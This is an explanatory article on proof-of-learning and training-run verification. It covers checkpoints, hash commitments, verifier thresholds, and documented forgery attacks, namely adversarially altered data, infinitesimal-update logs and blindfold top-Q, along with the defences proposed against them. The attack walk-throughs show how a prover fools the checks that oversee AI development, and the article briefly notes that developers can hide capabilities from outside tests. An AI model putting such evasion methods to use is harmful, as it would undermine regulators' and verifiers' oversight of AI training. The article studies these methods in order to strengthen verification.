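# Proof-of-Learning and Weight Snapshots: Verifying How an AI Model Was Trained

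## What does a proof about a training run have to show?

Training verification means establishing which data, code and settings were used to train an AI model, and how much computation the training took. Customers, courts and regulators usually have only the word of the company that trained the model. Since 2021 researchers have proposed protocols that would supply evidence, mostly by having the trainer keep intermediate copies of the model and having a checker repeat parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea as a way to settle who owns a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, and added chips that log pieces of the model while it trains.

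### How a run produces a model

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and an architecture that fixes how they combine with an input to give an output. Training begins with random initialization: a program draws the starting weights from a simple distribution centred on zero. The program then takes a small set of training examples, a batch, and measures how far the model's outputs on it are from the right answers. That measure is the loss. For each weight it also computes how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, which gives the gradient, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a gradient step:

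W_i = W_(i−1) − η · ∇L(W_(i−1))

Here W_i stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, which controls the size of the update. Most large runs use a more elaborate rule. Adam, a common one, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to scale the next update. These averages are the optimizer state, and resuming a run faithfully requires them.

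In a small run of 1,000 steps, the trainer might save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and the optimizer state, every 100 steps. Including the starting point, there would be eleven checkpoints, W_0, W_100 and so on to W_1000, with ten segments between them. Anyone who has W_300, the batches for steps 301 to 400 and the settings can redo those hundred steps and compare the result with W_400. The match will be close but rarely exact, because hardware rounds slightly differently from one run to the next. Redoing the segment takes a tenth of the run's compute and doesn't require redoing the earlier segments. The training transcript consists of the settings and code, the data in the order the run used it, and the checkpoints.

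### Prover, verifier and commitments

The prover is the party that trained the model and has to show how. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's account. A useful protocol needs two properties, which *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking scientific training runs, defines in the usual way. Completeness means that the verifier rarely rejects honest work, and soundness means that it rarely accepts dishonest work. The two are in tension because an honest repeat of the training never matches the original perfectly, so the verifier must tolerate some error, and a dishonest prover can try to exploit that tolerance.

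Both sides also need a way for the prover to fix facts early and reveal them later. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same one. A prover can therefore publish the hash of its training data, called a commitment, on the day the run starts and hand over the data a year later. The verifier then hashes the data it receives and checks that the result matches the commitment. If an outsider could guess the contents of the file, the prover mixes in a random number before hashing so that the outsider cannot confirm the guess. Jia and colleagues require commitments of this kind for private datasets. Without them, a dishonest prover could publish invented checkpoints and later construct data to fit them.

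A run has many checkpoints and far more batches, and the verifier will want to open only a few. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The prover hashes each item, then hashes the hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the prover to every item. To show later that a given batch was among 1,000 batches, the prover keeps the other 999 private and hands over that batch and at most ten hashes, called the Merkle path, from which the verifier recomputes the root.

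A commitment makes the prover settle its claims before it learns which parts the verifier will test. The claims can still be false, since a prover can commit to eleven checkpoints that it made up. But a prover who knew in advance that the verifier would test segments four and seven could compute those two honestly and invent the rest. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues' scheme chooses the segments using a random value that does not exist until the prover has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

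### Four claims that sound alike

People speak loosely of proving "how a model was trained", and the phrase covers at least four separate claims.

The weakest claim is that someone did the work. In the small example, this means that a party carried out the computation that leads from a random start to W_1000. Proof-of-learning aims to show this and to give some assurance that the party computed the steps correctly.

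A developer may also claim that its model was trained on certain data, such as a safety dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), call it data subtraction when a prover reports a dataset but secretly trains on only part of it. The verifier has the reported dataset, so it knows what to look for and can test the model for traces of examples from it.

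A rule against training on, say, instructions for cyberattacks needs the assurance that no other data went in, which is much harder to give. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) accordingly give their verifier separate queries for whether a sample was in the training data and whether it was absent. Choi and colleagues found that their test for traces of training examples did not help against data addition, because the verifier does not know which undeclared examples to test for. An account of every step can rule out additions. If the declared batches alone carry the model from each checkpoint to the next, little room remains for anything else. Suppose the trainer of the 1,000-step run slips in one secret batch after step 437. The segment from W_400 to W_500 will no longer reproduce, provided the batch moved the weights by more than the tolerance. The other nine segments will still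 reproduce, because each starts from its own saved checkpoint, so a verifier who tests one segment at random has a one-in-ten chance of noticing.

The last claim is that no other run took place. Even a perfect transcript can't establish this, because it describes one run and the claim concerns all the hardware that could have hosted another. Shavit suggests that companies start publishing hashed transcripts voluntarily, but acknowledges that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes a framework with two parts, one for checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate and within the rules, and one for detecting undeclared uses on known or hidden clusters of chips. A violator will choose whichever route is watched least well, so by the paper's reasoning the regime's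 overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Shavit's proposals include logging chips to cover the known clusters and tracking chip sales to address the hidden ones.

Some of these claims imply others. Choi and colleagues point out that any valid proof-of-training-data is also a proof-of-learning, because the amount of computation follows from the size of the dataset. The reverse does not hold, and even proving all of the first three claims does not prove the fourth.

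### Why the finished weights do not settle it

A model's final weights don't show who trained it, because a thief's copy is identical to the original. They are little better as evidence of what data was used, since many different training histories can end at the same weights. In a trivial example from Choi and colleagues, the prover claims that the final weights were its random starting point and that it took no training steps. Protocols need extra rules to exclude more plausible versions of this claim. Auditors now query models from outside, but this gives only partial information, and a developer can hide capabilities from such tests.

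However, the weights do carry a lot of information. Shavit observes that a piece of a model with millions of values is a nearly deterministic result of the data, the settings and the random seed, and that the odds of an unrelated run producing the same values are negligible. A verifier can therefore use the weights to check the prover's account of the training run. The main technical dispute in the field is whether a dishonest prover can construct a false account that passes this check.

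### Two settings, two kinds of cheat

In the 2021 setting, a company's model leaks and a rival presents it as its own. Both have the weights, so a court or arbitrator has to decide between them. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language companion to their paper, compares this to car ownership. A car belongs to whoever spent the money to acquire it, and a model likewise belongs to whoever spent the computation to train it. The honest trainer's run passed through intermediate states that nobody could have guessed in advance and that the thief never saw. The paper assumes that the thief knows the architecture, the final weights and even the training data, and lacks only the randomness of the original run. It counts a spoof, a false proof that passes, as a break of the scheme only if it takes less computation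 than honest training. That is reasonable for theft, because a thief who must do as much computation as an honest trainer has gained little by stealing. The same paper also considers a second use, in which a model's owner farms out training to workers it does not trust. *OVIG* (2026) develops that case into a commercial protocol in which a provider trains the model and commits to its record, a committee repeats randomly chosen parts, and the provider gets paid only if every repeated part passes.

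Two years later, Shavit considered a government checking companies on its territory, or states checking each other under a treaty. Here the suspect did train the model, and it holds the true transcript but wants to present a different one. Shavit looks at transcripts because data centers training harmless and dangerous models use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector can't tell them apart by looking at the machines. The rules he considers concern total computation, the content of the data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A prover who wants to evade them might willingly pay for a second training run to support a false account, so the cost barrier that protects an owner against a thief gives a treaty inspector little protection. Shavit defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript, under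 which the verifier should accept only the data and settings of the original run, but he left open how to achieve it.

Policy writing does not always distinguish proof-of-learning from proof-of-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses both under one heading as means of treaty verification, although the 2021 proof-of-learning paper never claimed that its design would stop a well-funded prover.

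### The covert adversary

Shavit and Choi et al. both assume that the prover is a "covert adversary". Aumann and Lindell introduced this term to cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) to fill a gap between two older models. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. A malicious party may do anything, and protecting against it tends to be inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought that most businesses and governments fall in between, because they will cheat if they expect to get away with it but the embarrassment of being caught would hurt them too much. Security against a covert adversary means that any attempt to cheat is detected with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor, so cheating may still succeed.

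This assumption makes spot checks useful. If a prover fabricates a share s of the segments and the verifier tests k segments at random, Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of catching at least one fabrication is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, as long as the prover commits before the draw. With four tests on the ten-segment run, a prover who invented three segments has at least a 76 percent chance of being caught, and one who invented a single segment has at least a 34 percent chance. A scientist with a reputation to lose would probably not accept even the 34 percent risk. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from the hidden training might, and Aumann and Lindell say explicitly that such adversaries weigh the risk against the gain. The model also requires that getting caught has consequences, including for a prover who stops cooperating. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt,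 as a financial auditor would.

### Why not repeat the whole run?

The obvious test is to repeat the whole training run, which is practical for small models. Verification in *SciCheck* takes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as one full training run, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model, but the models have at most 500,000 weights. Choi and colleagues note that at the scale regulators care about, a government that re-ran every training run would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even then, an approximate match would show only that the declared transcript leads to the model, and a sufficiently clever fake transcript might lead to it too.

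Because a full repeat is expensive, there is interest in testing only a few segments, which lowers the cost roughly in proportion. Sampling does much less to address the other objection, secrecy, because a verifier who tests the last segment of the example receives W_900, which is most of the way to the finished model. Developers guard weights, data and code as their main commercial assets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the sensitivity of this information, in some futures where states need such checks, to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

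Choi and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming a verifier that can see everything and keep it safe. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no connection to the outside world. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes. Later it loads the real data and checkpoints into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments, and releases only the verdict. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such clusters as an unsolved task.

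## How does proof-of-learning work?

Developers of neural networks already save checkpoints so that they can resume an interrupted run or go back to the best version of a model. Proof-of-learning uses those checkpoints as evidence of how the model was trained. In the protocol that Jia and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021, the prover trains as usual and keeps a log for the verifier. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, call this protocol "non-cryptographic". The protocol uses hashes and encryption to handle the log, but its protection against forgery depends on how gradient descent behaves.

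### What the prover records

Training usually goes through the dataset many times, and one full pass is an epoch. A run of E epochs with S steps each has T = E · S steps. At every step, the prover logs which examples the batch contained, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It also saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval (100 in the 1,000-step example).

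After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs the result with its private key, and publishes it with a time stamp. A thief who finds the published version can't read it or claim to have published it first. The logged hashes commit the prover to its training data, which can stay private until somebody disputes the model.

Under the simplified definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if anyone who starts from a logged state and applies the logged update lands within a set distance of the next logged state. A log with a few false entries fails this condition but may still pass a spot check. Jia and colleagues wanted to prevent that kind of spoof and three others, in which a thief recreates the original log exactly, builds a different valid log for the stolen model, or builds a valid log for a slightly altered copy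 that performs equally well.

### Checking the starting point

Before repeating any segment, the verifier has to check the initial weights, W_0. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. The verifier would then reproduce every segment of the log without detecting the theft.

The verifier uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether a set of numbers came from a given distribution. For each layer, the test compares the share of weights below each value with the share the claimed distribution predicts, and takes the largest gap. It converts that gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the claim is true. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value is below the chosen level. The prover must also pick its initialization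 method from a public list, because it could otherwise invent a distribution to fit the stolen weights.

Jia and colleagues measured how much training a prover could hide from this test. They used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The lowest p-value dropped below 0.01 after about seven steps for ResNet-20 and after one step for ResNet-50. At that point the models classified 10.5 percent and 1.1 percent of the images correctly, barely better than guessing, so a partly trained model can't pass as a fresh one.

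Honest provers can fail the test too. If the verifier tests 20 layers separately at the 1 percent significance level, an honest prover's initial weights will fail at least one test about 18 percent of the time. The usual remedy is to use a lower significance level for each layer, and the paper mentions one such correction.

Many developers start from an existing model rather than from random weights, so the prover must also supply a log for the starting model, and perhaps one for the model before that. The proof-of-learning paper calls this a chain of trust and acknowledges that it weakens with length, because the logs' chances of passing multiply. If each honest log passes 95 percent of the time, a chain of ten passes only about 60 percent of the time.

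### Choosing the segments

The verifier next computes the distance between each checkpoint and the next. In every epoch, it selects the Q segments between checkpoints in which the weights moved furthest, a rule called top-Q. For each selected segment, it checks the hashes of the data batches, repeats the training, and measures the difference between the resulting weights and the next logged checkpoint. If any of these differences exceeds the threshold δ, the verifier rejects the whole log.

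*Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* gives two reasons to expect false segments among the largest. Honest updates tend to be small, since large ones overshoot the point where the loss is lowest. A forger who wants to use less computation than the honest trainer has to get from a random start to the stolen weights in fewer steps, which means taking unusually large steps or leaving a gap somewhere in the log. The expectation is plausible, and the paper tests it on particular spoofs, but it does not prove that every forgery requiring less computation than honest training must contain a large false segment.

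Top-Q selection is also predictable, because a prover can compute the ranking from the logged weights before publishing them. The detection odds for random spot checks therefore no longer apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q can make Q genuine updates in every epoch with a huge learning rate, so that the verifier checks those updates and misses the false segment. They suggest using a larger Q, also checking some randomly chosen segments, or periodically checking the model's accuracy, which such large updates would probably ruin.

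### Setting the threshold

Let W′ stand for the weights that the verifier reaches when it repeats the segment beginning at step t. The reproduction error of the segment is

ε(t) = d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k))

where d is a measure of distance. The examples here use ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between weights, though the authors also tried three other measures. An error of 0.5 means little on its own, because larger networks have more weights and so tend to lie further apart. The authors therefore divide the largest error in the run by a reference distance:

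normalized reproduction error = max_t ε(t) / d_ref

To obtain d_ref, they train models with the same architecture, data and initialization method, but with different random starts and batch orders, and average the distance between the finished weights. It came to 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. Two parties who trained separately would end up about this far apart, so weights at that distance show no sign of a shared history. The threshold must satisfy

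max_t ε(t) < δ < d_ref

If δ is too low, honest logs fail, and if it approaches d_ref, the verifier accepts unrelated models. In their plain-language companion article, Jia and colleagues put δ about two orders of magnitude below d_ref, or roughly 0.7 for ResNet-20. The paper also suggests the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb, and says a law could prescribe acceptable values. The verifier has to calibrate δ before seeing the disputed log, because the error in honest logs varies with the hardware, architecture, data and checkpoint interval.

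A threshold set at a fixed share of d_ref is stricter for segments in which the weights moved far than for segments in which they barely moved. Nguyen and colleagues later instead divided each segment's error by the distance the weights moved in that segment.

### One verification by hand

Consider a network with two layers of one weight each, so that its output for an input x is w1 · w2 · x. It learns from examples in which the right answer y is about six times x. The loss is half the squared error, and with e = w1 · w2 · x − y, the gradient is (e · w2 · x, e · w1 · x). Each batch holds one example, the learning rate is 0.1, and one epoch has four steps. With k = 2, the log contains three checkpoints:

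| Checkpoint | w1 | w2 | Distance from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | |
| W_2 | 2.281 | 2.760 | 1.49 |
| W_4 | 2.240 | 2.730 | 0.05 |

Many pairs of weights multiply to six, so independent runs end in different places. Suppose they end 4 apart on average. Then d_ref = 4, and δ is a hundredth of that, or 0.04. Two weights are too few for a meaningful Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so assume the starting weights pass.

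With Q = 1, the verifier picks the segment from W_0 to W_2, where the weights moved further. The first logged batch is x = 1, y = 6. The network's output is 1 × 2 = 2, so e = −4 and the gradient is (−8, −4). The verifier subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights and gets (1.8, 2.4). The next batch is x = 1, y = 6.32. The output is now 4.32, so e = −2, the gradient is (−4.8, −3.6), and the new weights are (2.28, 2.76). These are 0.001 away from the logged W_2, a difference that rounding could explain. The normalized error is 0.00025, so the log passes.

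Suppose a thief steals the finished weights (2.24, 2.73). The thief draws new starting weights, (−0.5, 0.8), and logs the stolen weights as the next checkpoint. The verifier repeats the same two steps from there and reaches about (0.32, 0.49), which is 2.96 away from the logged checkpoint, or 74 times the threshold.

The honest log's other segment shows a weakness of a fixed threshold. The weights moved only 0.05 between W_2 and W_4, so a false entry could be wrong by most of that distance and still fall within the tolerance of 0.04.

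### Errors, storage and cost

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained both classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps, 78,000 steps in all. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, batch order and settings. Their largest errors, as a share of d_ref, were as follows:

| What they repeated | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each from its own checkpoint (k = 1) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
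| The whole run from W_0 | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A single training step can be reproduced almost perfectly, but repeating the full run produces a model nearly as far from the original as an unrelated one, because small numerical differences build up over thousands of steps. Deterministic operations, which are software settings that remove some of this randomness, cut the error by about 40 percent for ResNet-20 but did not reduce it for ResNet-50. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, when training probably became unstable.

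The researchers also varied the checkpoint interval. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, the error stayed substantially below that of repeating the full training run. They considered this their most important practical finding because it means the prover needs no extra storage. The log holds E · S / k copies of the weights, and saving them at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision halves the space with minimal added error.

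The verifier's bill moves in the other direction. It repeats Q segments of k steps in each epoch, which is a share Q · k / S of the whole run. With Q = 1, the authors' formulas give these combinations for the 78,000-step run:

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints stored | Share of training that the verifier repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 12 | 6,500 | 3 percent |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 100 percent |

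So the protocol can either avoid extra storage or reduce the compute needed for verification, but not both. With one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch has only one segment to choose from, so top-Q verification repeats the entire training run.

Top-Q also does little to protect the prover's data. If each example is equally likely to fall into a tested segment, the verifier can expect to receive a fraction 1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E of the dataset. With Q = 1, this is 40 percent at k = 1. At k = 12 it is 99.8 percent, although the verifier repeats only 3 percent of the steps. The verifier receives so much because each epoch goes through the same examples in a new order, and the verifier tests a different selection every time. One suggested remedy is for the two sides to compute jointly on encrypted data, which would add overhead.

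Storing hashes instead of weights would save far more space than lowering precision. The authors decided against it because repeating the training doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, so the hashes would not match. Nguyen and colleagues found a way around this in *SciCheck*. Their prover commits to an epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the other checkpoints. The verifier uses the root only to check that the prover has not replaced the remaining checkpoints, and compares the actual weights. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but the experiments, like those from 2021, used models much smaller than those that regulators worry about.

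### Why the authors expected forgery to fail

Jia and colleagues model each training step as the usual gradient update plus a small random term, z_t, from the hardware and low-level software. They prove that if these terms are independent and follow the same distribution at every step, the entropy of the training process grows linearly with the number of steps. Entropy here measures how many different paths the run could have taken, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The proof depends on the assumption about the noise, and the failed attempts to repeat full training runs are consistent with it. The result implies that a thief has practically no chance of recreating the original log exactly, and that the verifier must compare checkpoints segment by segment.

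However, a thief could use any log that passes verification, not just the original. The paper describes two realistic ways to produce one. The thief could train from a fresh start toward the stolen weights, or work backward from the stolen weights to something that looks like a random start.

#### Training forward

In the simplest version, the forger joins two pieces of real training by training a new model for a few steps from a valid random start and separately training the stolen model for one more epoch. A verifier can reproduce both pieces, and the only false entry is the jump between them. In experiments, that jump was about as large as d_ref and much larger than every genuine update, so top-Q with Q = 1 would find it. A verifier checking the same number of randomly chosen steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. The experiments covered two models, but the result is not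 surprising, since the weights of a barely trained model are unrelated to those of a finished model trained separately.

The forger could try to shrink the jump by adding a term to the loss that pulls the new model toward the stolen weights. But it would have to declare that term in the log, and an honest trainer could not have used it because it contains the final weights, which training has not yet produced. The forger could instead try to hide the pull in the training examples. According to the paper, gradient-based methods can't find such examples because the added term does not depend on them, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Searching without gradients took far more computation than training. These results rule out only the methods tested, and a better way of constructing the data could still exist.

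#### Working backward

To undo a step, the forger knows W_t and has to find the weights W_(t−1) that solve

W_(t−1) − W_t − η · ∇L(W_(t−1)) = 0

The unknown weights also determine the gradient, and for deep networks nobody knows a formula for the solution. The forger has to guess the weights, compute the gradient there, and correct the guess. Confirming even a perfect first guess takes one gradient computation, about as much work as an honest training step. In the paper's tests, the computation needed for inversion grew roughly ten times as fast as the computation needed for training.

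A forger might save effort by undoing the run in fewer, larger steps. One experiment tested this on LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, by inverting 50 steps in each of 35 repetitions. With learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error rose quickly after a few steps. Inverted logs for the larger classifiers had normalized errors of 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50. Both exceed a threshold of 0.01, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.02 would have accepted the ResNet-50 log.

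The forger must also arrive at starting weights that look random. When the classifiers were trained for 50 steps and all 50 were then inverted, the supposed starting weights failed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The lowest p-value was about 10^−28 for ResNet-20 and effectively zero for ResNet-50.

The paper also proves a second theorem, that running training in reverse has at least as much entropy as running it forward. This supports the claim that nobody can recover the original path, but it doesn't mean that forging a different one takes a lot of computation. If anything, having more histories that lead to the same weights gives the forger more to choose from. The paper conjectures that inverting a training run with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training. The abstract makes the broader claim that any illegitimate proof requires at least as much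 work as gradient descent itself. Neither the theorems nor the experiments establish this for a forger who uses some other method, and Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers constructed logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training.

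## How were false proofs made for models the forger had not trained?

Honest training starts with data and produces weights. A forger who already has the finished weights can work backwards, writing down a convenient series of checkpoints and then looking for data and settings that appear to produce them. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, released the same year as the protocol, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) got such logs past the verifier with less computation than training requires.

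### Altering the data to fit the checkpoints

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, with changes too small for a person to see. A program finds the changes by computing how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to control the gradient that an image produces during training. Their forger knows the stolen model and its settings, and can modify a dataset that the verifier has never seen.

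In the simplest version, the forger briefly trains a new model from a valid random start, then alters one batch so that a single training step on it moves the model to the stolen weights. This failed on CIFAR-10. After about as much computing time as honest training took, the forged log had a normalized reproduction error of 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest one. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not make it work either. They argue that images can produce only a small subset of the possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000. This explanation is incomplete because it counts only one image, and a batch of 128 images has more values than ResNet-20 has weights.

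The version that worked requires much less of the data. The forger spaces its checkpoints so closely that each lies within the verifier's tolerance δ of the next. It then alters each batch so that training on it barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights end almost where they began, which is close enough to the next logged checkpoint to pass. Suitable images are easy to make, because training on an image barely changes a model that already classifies it correctly and confidently. On CIFAR-10, a few rounds of adjusting the images cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

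The forged log's starting weights also have to pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which ignores each value's position in a layer. The forger can therefore draw a genuine random sample and arrange its values in the same rank order as the stolen weights. This passes the test and shortens the path the checkpoints have to cover.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, each forged step takes 31 gradient computations. Honest training took 78,000 steps with one computation each, so forgery is cheaper as long as the forged log has fewer than about 2,500 steps. A faster variant adjusts all the batches in a segment together. In measured computing time, the forgeries passed and cost less than training within these ranges:

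| Dataset and model | Honest steps | Forged steps, batches altered singly | Forged steps, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Too few steps leave the checkpoints too far apart, and too many make the forgery take longer than honest training. The researchers conclude that a verifier can't catch the attack by demanding a minimum number of steps. Their ImageNet result supports this, but on the CIFAR datasets, even the longest forgery that took no more time than honest training had less than a tenth as many steps.

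Checking more segments did not help the verifier. All experiments used a checkpoint interval of 100, which leaves three full segments per epoch. The forged CIFAR logs passed whether the verifier repeated one segment or all three. The forger did not need the owner's data either. The attack still worked when the researchers split CIFAR-10 into two halves, one for the owner and one for the forger, so comparing the two datasets would not show the verifier which one had been altered.

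### The reply from the protocol's authors

Fang and three colleagues, a group that included several of the protocol's authors, responded to the attack in the 2022 article *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They first objected that the verifier should set the checkpoint interval, and reported that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 with an interval of 10 instead of 100. Their later paper explains why. Deep learning software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so the gradient never quite reaches zero and the forger's weights still move slightly. Over a short segment, the error from honest training is so small that this movement exceeds a tolerance fitted to it.

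This is a good answer to the attack as Zhang and colleagues ran it, but it requires much more storage. An interval of 10 means storing 7,800 copies of the model, instead of the 200 needed for Jia and colleagues' one checkpoint per epoch. Zhang and colleagues' interval of 100 was already stricter than one checkpoint per epoch.

In their reply, the protocol's designers also noted that the honest errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 paper. They had seen errors that small only when the same machine created and checked a log, so they suspected that the attackers had tested on one machine, but they had no code to confirm this. Even if they were right, it is unclear that this helps their case, because smaller honest errors call for a tighter tolerance, which makes forgery harder. In their later paper, the designers ran their own version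 of the attack, and it passed verification on both CIFAR datasets with a normalized threshold of 0.008.

They proposed publishing only hashes of the training data, with a time stamp, so that a thief could not obtain the data and modify it, and they considered the problem "easily addressed" this way. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the split dataset suggests otherwise, because that forger used its own images, and anyone can hash altered images as easily as original ones. Having to publish hashes does make forgery more work, because the forger must prepare every batch in advance, including those the verifier will never test.

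Researchers disagree about how much computation the attack takes. Zhang and colleagues count three gradient computations for each round of adjustment. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that one part of a round, a second-order derivative, took more than twenty times as long as a gradient. If that figure is right, a 1,000-step forgery with ten rounds per step would take nearly twice as long as honest training, which contradicts the times that Zhang and colleagues measured. This weakens the case for this particular attack, but Fang and colleagues soon showed that the protocol was still insecure.

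### Forging without training

Zhang and colleagues' forger spent most of its effort on making the gradient small. But the size of an update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, and the prover reports the learning rate. In what Fang and colleagues call the infinitesimal update attack, the forger declares a learning rate close to zero. Any data then works, including random data, and the forger only has to compute evenly spaced weights between a random start and the stolen model. Fang and colleagues estimate that this takes at most one forward pass, a single run of the network without computing gradients, for each segment. An honest training step takes about three times as much computation, so with 100 steps per segment the forger needs about 1/300 of the computation of honest training.

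In the two-weight network from the worked example, the thief's random start, (−0.5, 0.8), lies 3.35 from the stolen weights, (2.24, 2.73). If the thief logs the straight line between them as 100 equal segments, each is 0.0335 long. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay where they were, so they end 0.0335 from the next logged checkpoint. Every segment passes because this distance is within the tolerance of 0.04.

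Shorter checkpoint intervals, the defence against Zhang and colleagues' attack, make this attack easier. Suppose the random starting weights are roughly the reference distance, d_ref, from those of a stolen ResNet-20. With a checkpoint after each of 78,000 steps, the gaps in the forged log are about 0.000013 of d_ref, while the honest error for a single step was 0.001. No fixed threshold can therefore accept the honest log and reject the forged one. In tests on both CIFAR classifiers, the forgeries passed even when the verifier repeated every segment.

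A verifier could refuse absurdly small learning rates, but that would leave the version with altered data. Fang and colleagues instead suggest a threshold that depends on how far the weights moved. Let g be the update in the log and g′ the update that the verifier obtains. The segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, the discrepancy must be smaller than the shorter of the two updates, which also keeps the angle between them below 60 degrees. In the forged segment above, g is 0.0335 long and g′ is almost zero, so the segment fails. The rule rejected both the infinitesimal forgeries and those of Zhang and colleagues. In all five runs, it still accepted a model trained honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Nguyen and colleagues' relative measure of error is based on the same reasoning.

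### Why the choice of segments must be unpredictable

A better threshold helps only with the segments that the verifier repeats, and under the top-Q rule the forger can influence which segments those are. Fang and colleagues carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, and called it "blindfold top-Q". Their forger computes five genuine updates per epoch with a large learning rate and fills in the rest by linear interpolation. With Q = 5, the verifier selected the five genuine updates every time and the log passed. With one checkpoint per step, the forger does about a third of the work of honest training.

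The attack requires the forger to know Q, or at least guess an upper limit. Keeping Q secret would help somewhat, though a cautious forger could add more genuine updates. The infinitesimal attack depends less on knowing the verifier's secrets, because its gaps can be far smaller than any tolerance a verifier could reasonably choose.

Random selection removes the forger's control over which segments are tested. If a fraction q of the segments is false and the verifier draws m at random after the prover has committed, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − q)^m. For q = 1 percent and m = 50, this is about 39 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes 299 draws. The chance does not depend on the total number of segments, so 50 tests work as well for a run with a million segments as for one with a thousand if the same fraction is false. In the blindfold attack with one checkpoint per step, 385 of the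 390 updates in each epoch are false. A single random draw would hit one of them 98.7 percent of the time, whereas the top-Q rule with Q = 5 never does.

Drawing a false segment exposes the forgery only if that segment fails the test. In the infinitesimal attack, every segment is false (q is 100 percent), but none fails under a fixed threshold, so the chance of detection is zero however many segments the verifier draws. If a false segment fails with probability c when tested, the chance of detection over m draws becomes 1 − (1 − c · q)^m.

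Random draws can also miss a forgery that the top-Q rule catches. In a log spliced from two genuine runs, only the jump between them is false. If that jump is one of 400 segments, fifty random draws include it about 12 percent of the time, while the top-Q rule finds it at once. That one false segment is enough for a thief to claim the entire model. It is therefore sensible to use both rules, as Jia and colleagues had suggested.

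### Is the log valid, and who came first?

Fang and colleagues argue that the protocol uses one procedure to settle two different questions: whether gradient descent could have produced the logged steps, which they call validity, and which party trained the model first, or precedence. A valid log establishes precedence only if nobody can start from the finished weights and construct a valid log with less computation than training requires.

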